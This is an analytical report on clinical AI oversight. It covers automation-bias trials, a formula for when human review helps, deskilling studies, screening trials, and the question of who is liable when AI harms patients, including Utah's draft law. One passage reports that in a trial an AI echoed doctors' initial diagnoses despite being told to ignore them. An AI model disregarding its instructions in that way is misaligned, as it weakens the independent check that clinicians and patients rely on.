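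Supporters of a general AI law sometimes make the ethical argument that people are owed the same protection from AI everywhere. This is persuasive for discrimination, since an unfair program wrongs a borrower and a patient in much the same way. It is less persuasive for consent and loyalty, because a bank may bargain with its customers and doesn't owe them the fiduciary duty a doctor owes patients. A general law can set minimum duties for both banks and doctors without settling what else doctors owe their patients.

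Cost is the hardest objection for supporters of healthcare rules to dismiss, because it applies even to ethical duties that involve no paperwork. If patients may refuse AI, a hospital must keep paying people who can do the work without it, and that money could have paid for other care. Medicine already accepts similar trade-offs, since asking for consent takes time that doctors could spend on other patients, but each new duty still has to be worth what patients give up for it.

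## Whether clinicians catch the errors AI makes

Reviewers who improve a weak AI's results can worsen those of a more accurate one, so the safety case for prior review depends on how many errors reviewers catch and how many they add.

### The arithmetic of a second look

Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is then:

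e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Here e(1 − c) is the rate of errors the reviewer misses, and (1 − e)f is the rate of errors the reviewer adds. The table shows the result for a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 4% of correct outputs.

| AI's error rate | AI errors that remain | Errors the reviewer adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 7.6% |
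| 5% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 4.4% |

With this reviewer, an error rate of 20% falls to 11.2%, but one of 5% rises to 5.8%.

Review lowers the error rate only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. This means ec > (1 − e)f, or equivalently e > f/(c + f), where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns. For a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 4% of correct outputs, the threshold is 0.04/0.64, or 6.25%. Raising the catch rate to 90% would lower the threshold to about 4.3%, while instead cutting wrongful overrides to 1% would lower it to about 1.6%. With a fairly accurate AI, avoiding needless overrides can therefore matter more than catching extra errors.

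These thresholds assume that all errors are equally harmful. At an AI error rate of 5%, the reviewer catches 30 errors in every 1,000 outputs and adds 38, so review is still worthwhile if the average error caught would have done at least 1.27 times as much harm as the average error added.

The formula treats *c* as fixed, but a reviewer who sees one error a month may look less carefully than one who sees several a day. The formula also compares reviewed AI with AI working alone, while most trials compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. Those trials can show that AI helps doctors, but the safety argument for prior review requires evidence that doctors with AI do better than AI alone.

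### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, a team from Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan tested whether doctors notice errors in an AI's advice. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

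The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fits the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. Scores for the top-choice diagnosis were 76.1% and 90.5%, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, a reasonable alternative diagnosis earned half marks, so these figures are not simply the share of patients diagnosed correctly.

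These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each vignette where it appeared, a large effect for doctors who had just been taught to question AI.

But the comparison group received good advice, so the gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the lack of good advice. A third group working without AI would have allowed the two effects to be measured separately. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure of automation bias that counts only cases in which someone reaches the right answer and then abandons it for the AI's wrong one. Other evidence suggests that bad advice is itself harmful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong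 AI advice reduced accuracy below the level reached without advice.

The Lahore trial also can't show whether the training helped. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and diagnosis, that every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

An older experiment covered in the same review allows a rough estimate of *c* and *f*. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

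Those figures give the very experienced radiologists a *c* of 45.5% and an *f* of 17.7%. By the formula, they would improve on an AI only if it was wrong more than about 28% of the time. Inexperienced radiologists would help only if it was wrong about half the time. These thresholds are probably too pessimistic for a clinic, since the readings had no consequences and a slightly wrong rating counted as an error. They still show why a hospital should measure its reviewers' performance before relying on it.

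Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A trusted colleague's wrong second opinion can therefore mislead a doctor much as wrong AI advice can.

An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark a cancer. In a small eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined the same cases with and without AI prompts. The median reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when working without prompts, and 39% when working with them. The test set contained far more AI errors than readers would see in a normal day's work, but the result suggests that a hospital can't estimate *c* by testing how well its radiologists read unaided, because they may catch fewer cancers when an unmarked scan reassures them.

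### Warning doctors about doubtful advice

The Lahore researchers then tried to reduce the problem in a trial of 72 AI-trained physicians, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six vignettes, and the advice they received contained serious planted errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging results from three language models of different families.

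Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anywhere from very small to very useful. Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial doesn't show whether one cue accounted for most of the improvement.

Planted errors may also make the traffic light seem more effective than it would be in a hospital. Other models were unlikely to repeat a mistake that a researcher had put into ChatGPT's answer. But when a model makes its own mistake on a difficult case, other models may make the same one for the same reason, and the doctor would see a green light next to bad advice.

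If the traffic light worked on natural errors, both sides of the dispute could use its ratings. Supporters of prior review could direct doctors' attention to the worst outputs, and supporters of system-level oversight could automatically hold back doubtful outputs and let the others through. The trial measured only how the cues affected doctors, so it can't show which arrangement would be safer.

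Explaining an AI's answer may be less useful than warning clinicians that it could be wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect. A red warning light gives clinicians a reason to reconsider a wrong answer that they might otherwise accept because its explanation is persuasive.

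### Before or after the doctor's own judgement

A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) first drew attention to the gap between an AI's performance and that of doctors using it. Fifty physicians worked through diagnostic vignettes. Access to GPT-4 barely improved their scores (76% with it, 74% without), even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether a better workflow would close the gap. They gave 70 US physicians a customised version of GPT-4 and up to six vignettes based on real patients. In one group, the AI gave its opinion before the doctor answered. In the other, the doctor answered first and could then revise. In both groups, the AI could set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed. The researchers planted no errors, so any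 wrong advice came from the model.

Doctors averaged 75% with ordinary resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used AI. Compared with the 2024 result, this is encouraging for doctors who want to use AI, but it is much weaker support for prior review because there is no sign that adding a doctor improved on the AI's own answers. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit or loss.

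In the doctor-first group, the AI was in effect reviewing the doctor. The researchers could see its influence more closely there by comparing each doctor's answers before and after the AI's input. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, usually by a single point.

The order made little difference to total scores, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This seems to conflict with Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which describes research finding that people, including physicians, who saw an AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. Both results make sense if the AI is usually right, because deferring to it then raises a doctor's average score while making the doctor less likely to catch its occasional errors. A hospital that chose its workflow by average score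 might therefore end up with doctors who catch fewer of the AI's errors.

Letting the doctor go first also has a drawback, because the AI may copy the doctor. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of doctor-first cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened even though the AI was told to ignore what the doctor had written. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI form its opinion from the notes alone and showing it only after the doctor has answered.

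*AI Consilium* reports that meta-analyses published in 2026 found that clinicians assisted by language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely between models and types of case, and there was a substantial risk of publication bias, meaning that researchers may have been less likely to publish disappointing results. The meta-analyses again compared assisted clinicians with unaided ones, not with AI alone.

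The reviewer's expertise also matters. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less-experienced physicians diagnose rare blood disorders but did not help specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. The doctors who gain most from an AI's advice may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong. This supports the American Medical Association's demand that a reviewer be able to do the task without AI, but it also means that the best reviewers may be people who hardly need the tool.

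### Natural errors and real patients

Researchers can study errors without waiting for thousands of cases by planting them. In practice, the rarer wrong advice is, the less it matters how often doctors follow it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which readers assessed lung tissue with and without an AI called PulmoFoundation. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Thirty-two readings became less accurate after the AI's input, and 12 of those, or 0.2% of the total, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

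These figures are far more reassuring than the Lahore results, but they don't show that the readers were good at catching errors, because a reader who would have been wrong anyway doesn't count as harmed, even if they accepted the AI's mistake. If the AI is wrong in 2.3% of cases, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors does better than the AI only if they overturn fewer than about 1.4% of its correct answers. Few reviewers in the experiments described so far came close to that.

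A trial in Kenya found the opposite problem from automation bias. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. For half of them, a language model checked the record at important points such as diagnosis and treatment. A green signal meant no action, yellow meant advice, and red meant the clinician should review the decision, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025).

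An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet the clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. So clinicians who accept bad advice too easily in one setting may resist good advice in another, perhaps because a red alert means that they have made a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

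Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians in the AI group did write better notes and treatment plans. Most patients had short-term infections, and few treatments failed in either group, so even good advice had little room to improve the outcome. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* also reports the researchers' warning that the results may not carry over to richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

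The Kenyan trial shows how high *f* can be when clinicians decide what to do with mostly good advice, though it did not directly test prior review, because the AI checked the clinician. If clinicians had reviewed the same advice before it took effect, they would have blocked or diluted much of it.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a form of on-the-loop oversight at a Boston clinic. Google's system AMIE, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, interviewed 100 patients by text before their urgent care appointments. A physician watched each chat live and could interrupt if the patient was at risk or became very distressed, but no physician had to stop a chat.

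By the rule of three, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of 3%. The supervising physicians also spoke to each patient afterwards and corrected any mistakes, so the absence of stops doesn't mean AMIE made no errors. Because no emergencies arose, the study can't show how reliably a watching physician would catch one. The clinic excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care.

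AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of patients. That figure may be slightly inflated, because the treating clinicians received the list before the appointment and it may have influenced their diagnoses. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and worse value for money. This suggests that doctors reviewing AI output may be more useful for noticing practical problems, such as a patient being unable to get to a suggested test, than for spotting wrong diagnoses.

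### How the Swedish trial divided up the reading

The largest randomised trial here tested how many radiologists should review an AI's work, not whether they should review it at all. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results from about 106,000 women in Sweden. Under standard care, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

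According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader and that the reading workload fell by 44.3%.

Radiologists in the AI group found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the standard group. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, a measure called specificity. Interval cancers, which come to light between screenings or within two years of the last one, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could easily be chance, but the result was enough to show that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse.

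The trial captured natural errors in real patients, with enough follow-up to reveal many cancers that the radiologists missed, so it is much stronger evidence than any vignette study. But sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group found more cancers that would never have harmed anyone, its sensitivity would rise without any benefit to those women. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

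The trial supports reducing human review where software rates the risk as low, but a radiologist still judged every scan before the woman got her result, and that reading was probably useful. When researchers applied the version of the software used in the trial to past Norwegian screening scans, about 13% of the cancers found at screening had scored below 10. A programme that let the software clear scans with those scores alone would have missed these cancers. With a newer version, the figure was 6.5%. Each such improvement leaves the single reader fewer cancers to catch among a very large number of normal scans, which is how the formula predicts review will lose its value.

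Some evidence supports letting AI read mammograms without a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that compared several ways of reading the same women's scans. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the trial's test for being no worse. One radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many as two radiologists. Before removing the last human reader, a screening programme would also want to know how many false alarms AI produced by itself and how many interval cancers followed.

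AI has improved radiologists' performance in these trials much more clearly than it has improved doctors' reasoning about vignettes. Sánchez suggests that this is because a radiologist can check a marked region quickly by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits research showing that people defer to an AI more when its answers are harder to verify. If the explanation is right, prior review will work best for outputs that are easy to check. Reviewing a complicated treatment plan would take almost as long as writing one, and few hospitals will provide that much time.

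### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Deskilling would lower the formula's *c* over time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the same doctors worked with the software on some days and without it on others, depending on the date.

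The comparison covered only colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A drop of 6 percentage points in so short a time is worrying because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers.

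The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

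A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, but once adjusted, the rates before and after AI did not differ significantly.

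The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The Norwegian software made no significant difference to experienced doctors even while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so on days without it they may have half expected a marker to appear and searched less actively. That would be a bad habit rather than a lost skill, and it might disappear sooner.

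There is little evidence about trainees. Only seven of the Norwegian doctors were inexperienced, and three of those did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring. None of this research measured how well doctors notice the AI's mistakes while it is running, which is the skill that matters most for prior review. A doctor could remain good at unaided colonoscopy and still trust the AI's markers too much.

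### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Even a skilled, attentive reviewer can judge only the outputs they see. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

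Doctors could examine each alert and dismiss the false ones, but when the program missed a case of sepsis, there was no alert to examine. A doctor who later diagnosed the sepsis would have seen one missed patient rather than a pattern. The researchers found the problem by comparing the program's predictions with the outcomes of thousands of patients. Even if doctors had followed the strictest rule of prior review and judged every alert correctly, the hospital could have gone on using a program that missed most of the patients it was supposed to find.

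## Who answers when a patient is harmed

A doctor can't respond to a sepsis alert that never appeared, but the family of a patient who dies of untreated sepsis may still sue that doctor. Oversight arrangements affect both who can prevent harm and who is blamed for it, and they are not always the same person.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person controlled it and could have foreseen the result. A program that learns from data may behave in ways neither its developer nor its user could have predicted. If it then injures someone, there may be nobody it is fair to blame.

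For clinical AI, this gap is probably smaller than it sounds. Engineers who build a program for reading CT scans can't predict which bleeds it will miss, but they can measure how many it misses, and a hospital can decide whether that rate is acceptable. It is fair to ask people who knowingly accepted an error rate to answer for its consequences.

The harder problem for an injured patient is the practical one of proving which organisation failed, since several each control part of the system. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, said that patients may struggle to learn a product's inner workings or to propose a reasonable alternative design. The parties may also blame one another or have contracts that shift liability between them. Michelle Mello, who worked with Cohen on the same report, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues.

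The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the opposite danger, in which people blame someone who had little control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice at taking over.

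A contract can create a moral crumple zone in medicine. Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) describes an Alabama family's wrongful-death case involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A rule meant to protect patients by giving physicians final authority may therefore also protect the developer. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do.

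Public opinion may be slower to change. Johns Hopkins researchers found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. The researchers attribute this to people thinking that the human operator controls the technology, so responsibility "unduly shifts" to that person.

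### Why patients may still want one name

One argument for naming a clinician as responsible is that an injured patient can't investigate a chain of software contracts while she is ill, but she can find a doctor who has a licence and insurance. Doctors who expect to answer for an AI's output also have a reason to check it properly. At a discussion covered by Medical Economics, an AMA panellist said that physicians who use AI should understand that "they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The panellist also wanted the law to make developers disclose what their tools can do.

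Whether holding a named doctor responsible protects patients depends on whether that doctor could have prevented the harm. A radiologist who has the images, enough time and the power to reject a finding can prevent harm, so the prospect of blame may make them more careful. A doctor can't be more careful about a prescription issued in their name that they never saw. Blaming them gives the patient someone to complain about but doesn't make the next prescription safer.

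Whoever compensates the patient first need not bear the final cost. A hospital could pay her and then recover the money from the developer. She would deal with one organisation, and the developer would still have a reason to fix its software.

### One wrong renewal

In the earlier example, a woman who takes chlorthalidone doesn't tell the chatbot about a hospital test that showed dangerously low potassium. If this happened in the later stages of Doctronic's pilot in Utah, no doctor would see her renewal before it went out. The software could renew the drug, and two weeks later she could be back in hospital with an abnormal heart rhythm.

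If her own doctor had made this mistake, a short line of responsibility would run from a named clinician to a licence, a medical board and a malpractice insurer. The analysis *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (Jaiswal and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, August 2026, as summarised by Nonalgorithmic) contrasts this with automated renewal, where the line runs through five parties. The table applies the paper's list to this patient.

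| Party | What might have prevented the harm | Why that party may not answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Doctronic) | Obtaining her test results, or refusing to renew this drug without them | Its terms of service limit what she can claim and how |
| Contracted physician | Noticing, when reviewing earlier requests, that the software lacked test results | Never saw her request |
| State agency | Taking the drug off the list, or requiring a recent blood test | US states are generally immune from lawsuits over approvals they grant |
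| Pharmacist | Referring the renewal to a Doctronic physician | Sees what looks like an ordinary refill |
| Patient | Mentioning the test | May not have known that it mattered |

Doctronic and the state have the most to answer for, because only they could have changed what information the software required before renewing the drug. The software probably never received her test result and, as Jaiswal and colleagues put it, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The pharmacist and the contracted physician would probably have lacked the result too.

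Yet a claim against Doctronic could be difficult. The company's terms, as Jaiswal and colleagues describe them, deny that the service creates a physician–patient relationship, which a malpractice claim usually requires. The terms also cap damages and require individual arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. The state's agreement excuses Doctronic from the normal requirement to keep and supply medical records. Without a record of the conversation, the woman would struggle to prove that the chatbot never asked about recent blood tests.

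The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that its agreements waive only state enforcement and don't shield anyone from liability. Patients can still sue for malpractice, and companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms. Before enrolling anyone, a company must either buy malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or insure itself.

The insurance requirement is valuable because a patient who wins a lawsuit against a company with no money collects nothing. Self-insurance is weaker protection, since it lasts only as long as the company can pay. The ban on broad disclaimers is also open to dispute. Doctronic could argue that a cap limits its liability without disclaiming it, and that arbitration changes only where the patient brings her claim. To preserve patients' remedies in practice, Utah could prohibit both terms and restore the duty to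 keep records.

The state also points to the physician named on every prescription, but this physician had no chance to stop the renewal, and the state has agreed not to enforce several conduct rules against them. The woman might need to know what went wrong before she could tell where to complain. The office handles general concerns about a pilot, the Division of Professional Licensing handles complaints about a practitioner's conduct, and the Division of Consumer Protection handles deceptive business practices.

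### Mock jurors and the doctor who overrules AI

When a clinician does see the AI's output, jurors' judgment may depend partly on whether the clinician agreed with it. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested this in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave 652 adults a malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The researchers kept the radiologist's mistake the same but varied what they told participants about AI.

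The exact percentages below come from Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), and the two approximate ones come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | About 50% |
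| AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 130 people, and a difference of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The AI's flag raised the share siding with the patient by 16.6 points, which is probably a real effect, but the 6-point benefit of an AI that made the same mistake may be due to chance. In a second case, in which a radiologist missed a lung cancer that an AI had flagged, 78.7% sided with the patient.

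Blaming the radiologist more after a flag is reasonable, because someone who was warned and still missed the bleed has less of an excuse than someone who wasn't. Even a flag that is wrong half the time is a strong warning, because far fewer than half of head scans show a bleed. On that view, participants who heard about the false alarms may have become too lenient.

But jurors see only the case that ended badly. Suppose the software flags 100 scans and 50 are false alarms. A radiologist who correctly dismisses those 50 spares 50 patients an unnecessary follow-up, and nobody goes to court over it. If the same radiologist dismisses one real bleed, the flag becomes evidence against them. Knowing the software's error rate gives jurors some idea of the decisions they can't see.

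A defence lawyer can use that figure only if someone has measured it and the hospital can obtain it. American hospitals will find it harder to obtain for some tools once the federal requirement for model cards ends on December 28.

### The pressure to agree

A radiologist who thinks an AI's flag is false can still order another scan to protect themselves legally. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious. The pressure is mainly to accept the AI's flags, because a radiologist who finds a bleed that the software missed has little legal reason to keep quiet about it.

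Fear of a lawsuit affects the safety case for prior review. It may stop some radiologists from dismissing real bleeds, which would help patients, but it also makes them less willing to correct false alarms, even ones they recognise. A hospital that relies on radiologists to catch the software's false alarms is asking them to take a legal risk each time they overrule it.

Radiologists can reduce that risk by also reading the scan before they see the AI's result. A study by Bernstein and colleagues in *Nature Health* (2026) used the same brain-bleed case, according to Penn State, in which the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist missed it. About 75% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand.

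The patient's injury was the same both times, so the jurors apparently gave credit for effort or independence. A first reading without AI is also a sensible precaution against automation bias. But a second reading takes time, and hospitals often buy this software to save time. Radiology Business notes that practices will have to weigh efficiency against how a jury might see their workflow. A radiologist whose hospital allows time for only one reading would bear the extra legal risk, even though someone else set the schedule.

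The pattern extends beyond scans. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting advice to give standard care, but a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care instead got no similar protection.

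All these participants read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together before deciding. Many malpractice claims also settle before trial. The results may not apply in countries where court-appointed experts determine liability. This difference led Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) to extend the research beyond the United States in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Still, doctors may defer because they expect to lose in court, even if real juries would be more lenient.

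### The AMA's division of responsibility

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy the tools, with separate duties for each (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The argument, according to Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026), is that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when they don't control much of a tool's development and deployment.

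The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such a clause makes one party cover the other's legal losses, so a hospital could have to pay for a defect in software it could not change. Limiting these clauses would leave more of the cost with the company that can fix the defect.

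In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. A hospital or insurer that requires a particular tool should be responsible for the tool's harmful errors. AI companies would also have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations.

The case for protecting doctors from liability is strongest when they couldn't have found the error. Legal and medical experts cited by Bettelheim point to triage software, which might misjudge how ill a patient is without the doctor knowing. The AMA's example is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor can't check. In these cases, moving liability to the developer or hospital places it with someone who can prevent the error from happening again.

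However, "used as intended" could cover much more than that. A doctor might follow a diagnostic program's instructions exactly and still accept an answer that any competent colleague would have questioned. If the new law protected this doctor, the patient would have to pursue the developer instead and face the problems of proof that Cohen describes. The AMA also wants physicians to have the final say over AI. It can ask for that and still oppose liability for hidden defects without contradicting itself, but exempting physicians from liability for careless review would be much harder to justify.

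Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor AI systems' performance, because flaws in a "black box" are hard to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each group has a reasonable point about what it can't control, but its position would leave more of the work to others.

### Utah's draft

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft legislation on November 24, 2026, for the state's 2027 session. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office says it is "not set in stone". Like the AMA's approach, it is meant to match liability to control, but it distinguishes clinicians who review an output from people who run a system without such review.

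Under the draft, as Nonalgorithmic explains it, clinicians don't fall below the standard of care merely by using AI or declining to use it. When a clinician follows a mistaken AI output, the court presumes they met the standard unless something the system displayed could reasonably have exposed the mistake. The patient can overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake. The presumption doesn't protect the hospital or the developer, including from claims about how they chose, configured or monitored the system.

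This "reasonably detectable" test is better than a blanket shield for doctors who use a tool as intended, because a doctor who reviews its output carelessly can still be liable. The test would protect a doctor who relied on a risk score calculated from another patient's blood result if nothing on the screen showed the mix-up, but not one who approved penicillin on a screen that listed the patient's penicillin allergy. In cases between these extremes, a jury would decide what a reasonable provider should have noticed, and jurors who already know the outcome may think the clues were obvious.

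If a system acts before a clinician has reviewed its output, the draft treats whoever controls the system as a healthcare provider. Patients could sue the developer for malpractice, along with anyone who has the "authority or practical ability" to deploy, configure, direct, constrain or disable the system. No agreement with the state could waive that liability.

A patient could also recover the full amount from any one controller. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and finds the developer 80% at fault and a hospital 20%. If the developer is bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, the patient gets $200,000. Under the draft, she could collect the whole $1 million from the hospital. The controllers, rather than the patient, would bear the risk that one of them can't pay.

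The woman with low potassium would be in a stronger position under this draft. Doctronic would be a controller, so she could sue it as a provider without first proving they had a physician–patient relationship. She would still have to show that the renewal fell below the standard of care. The contracted physician might also be a controller if they set the protocol or could switch the system off. The pharmacist probably wouldn't be one, because they can only question individual renewals.

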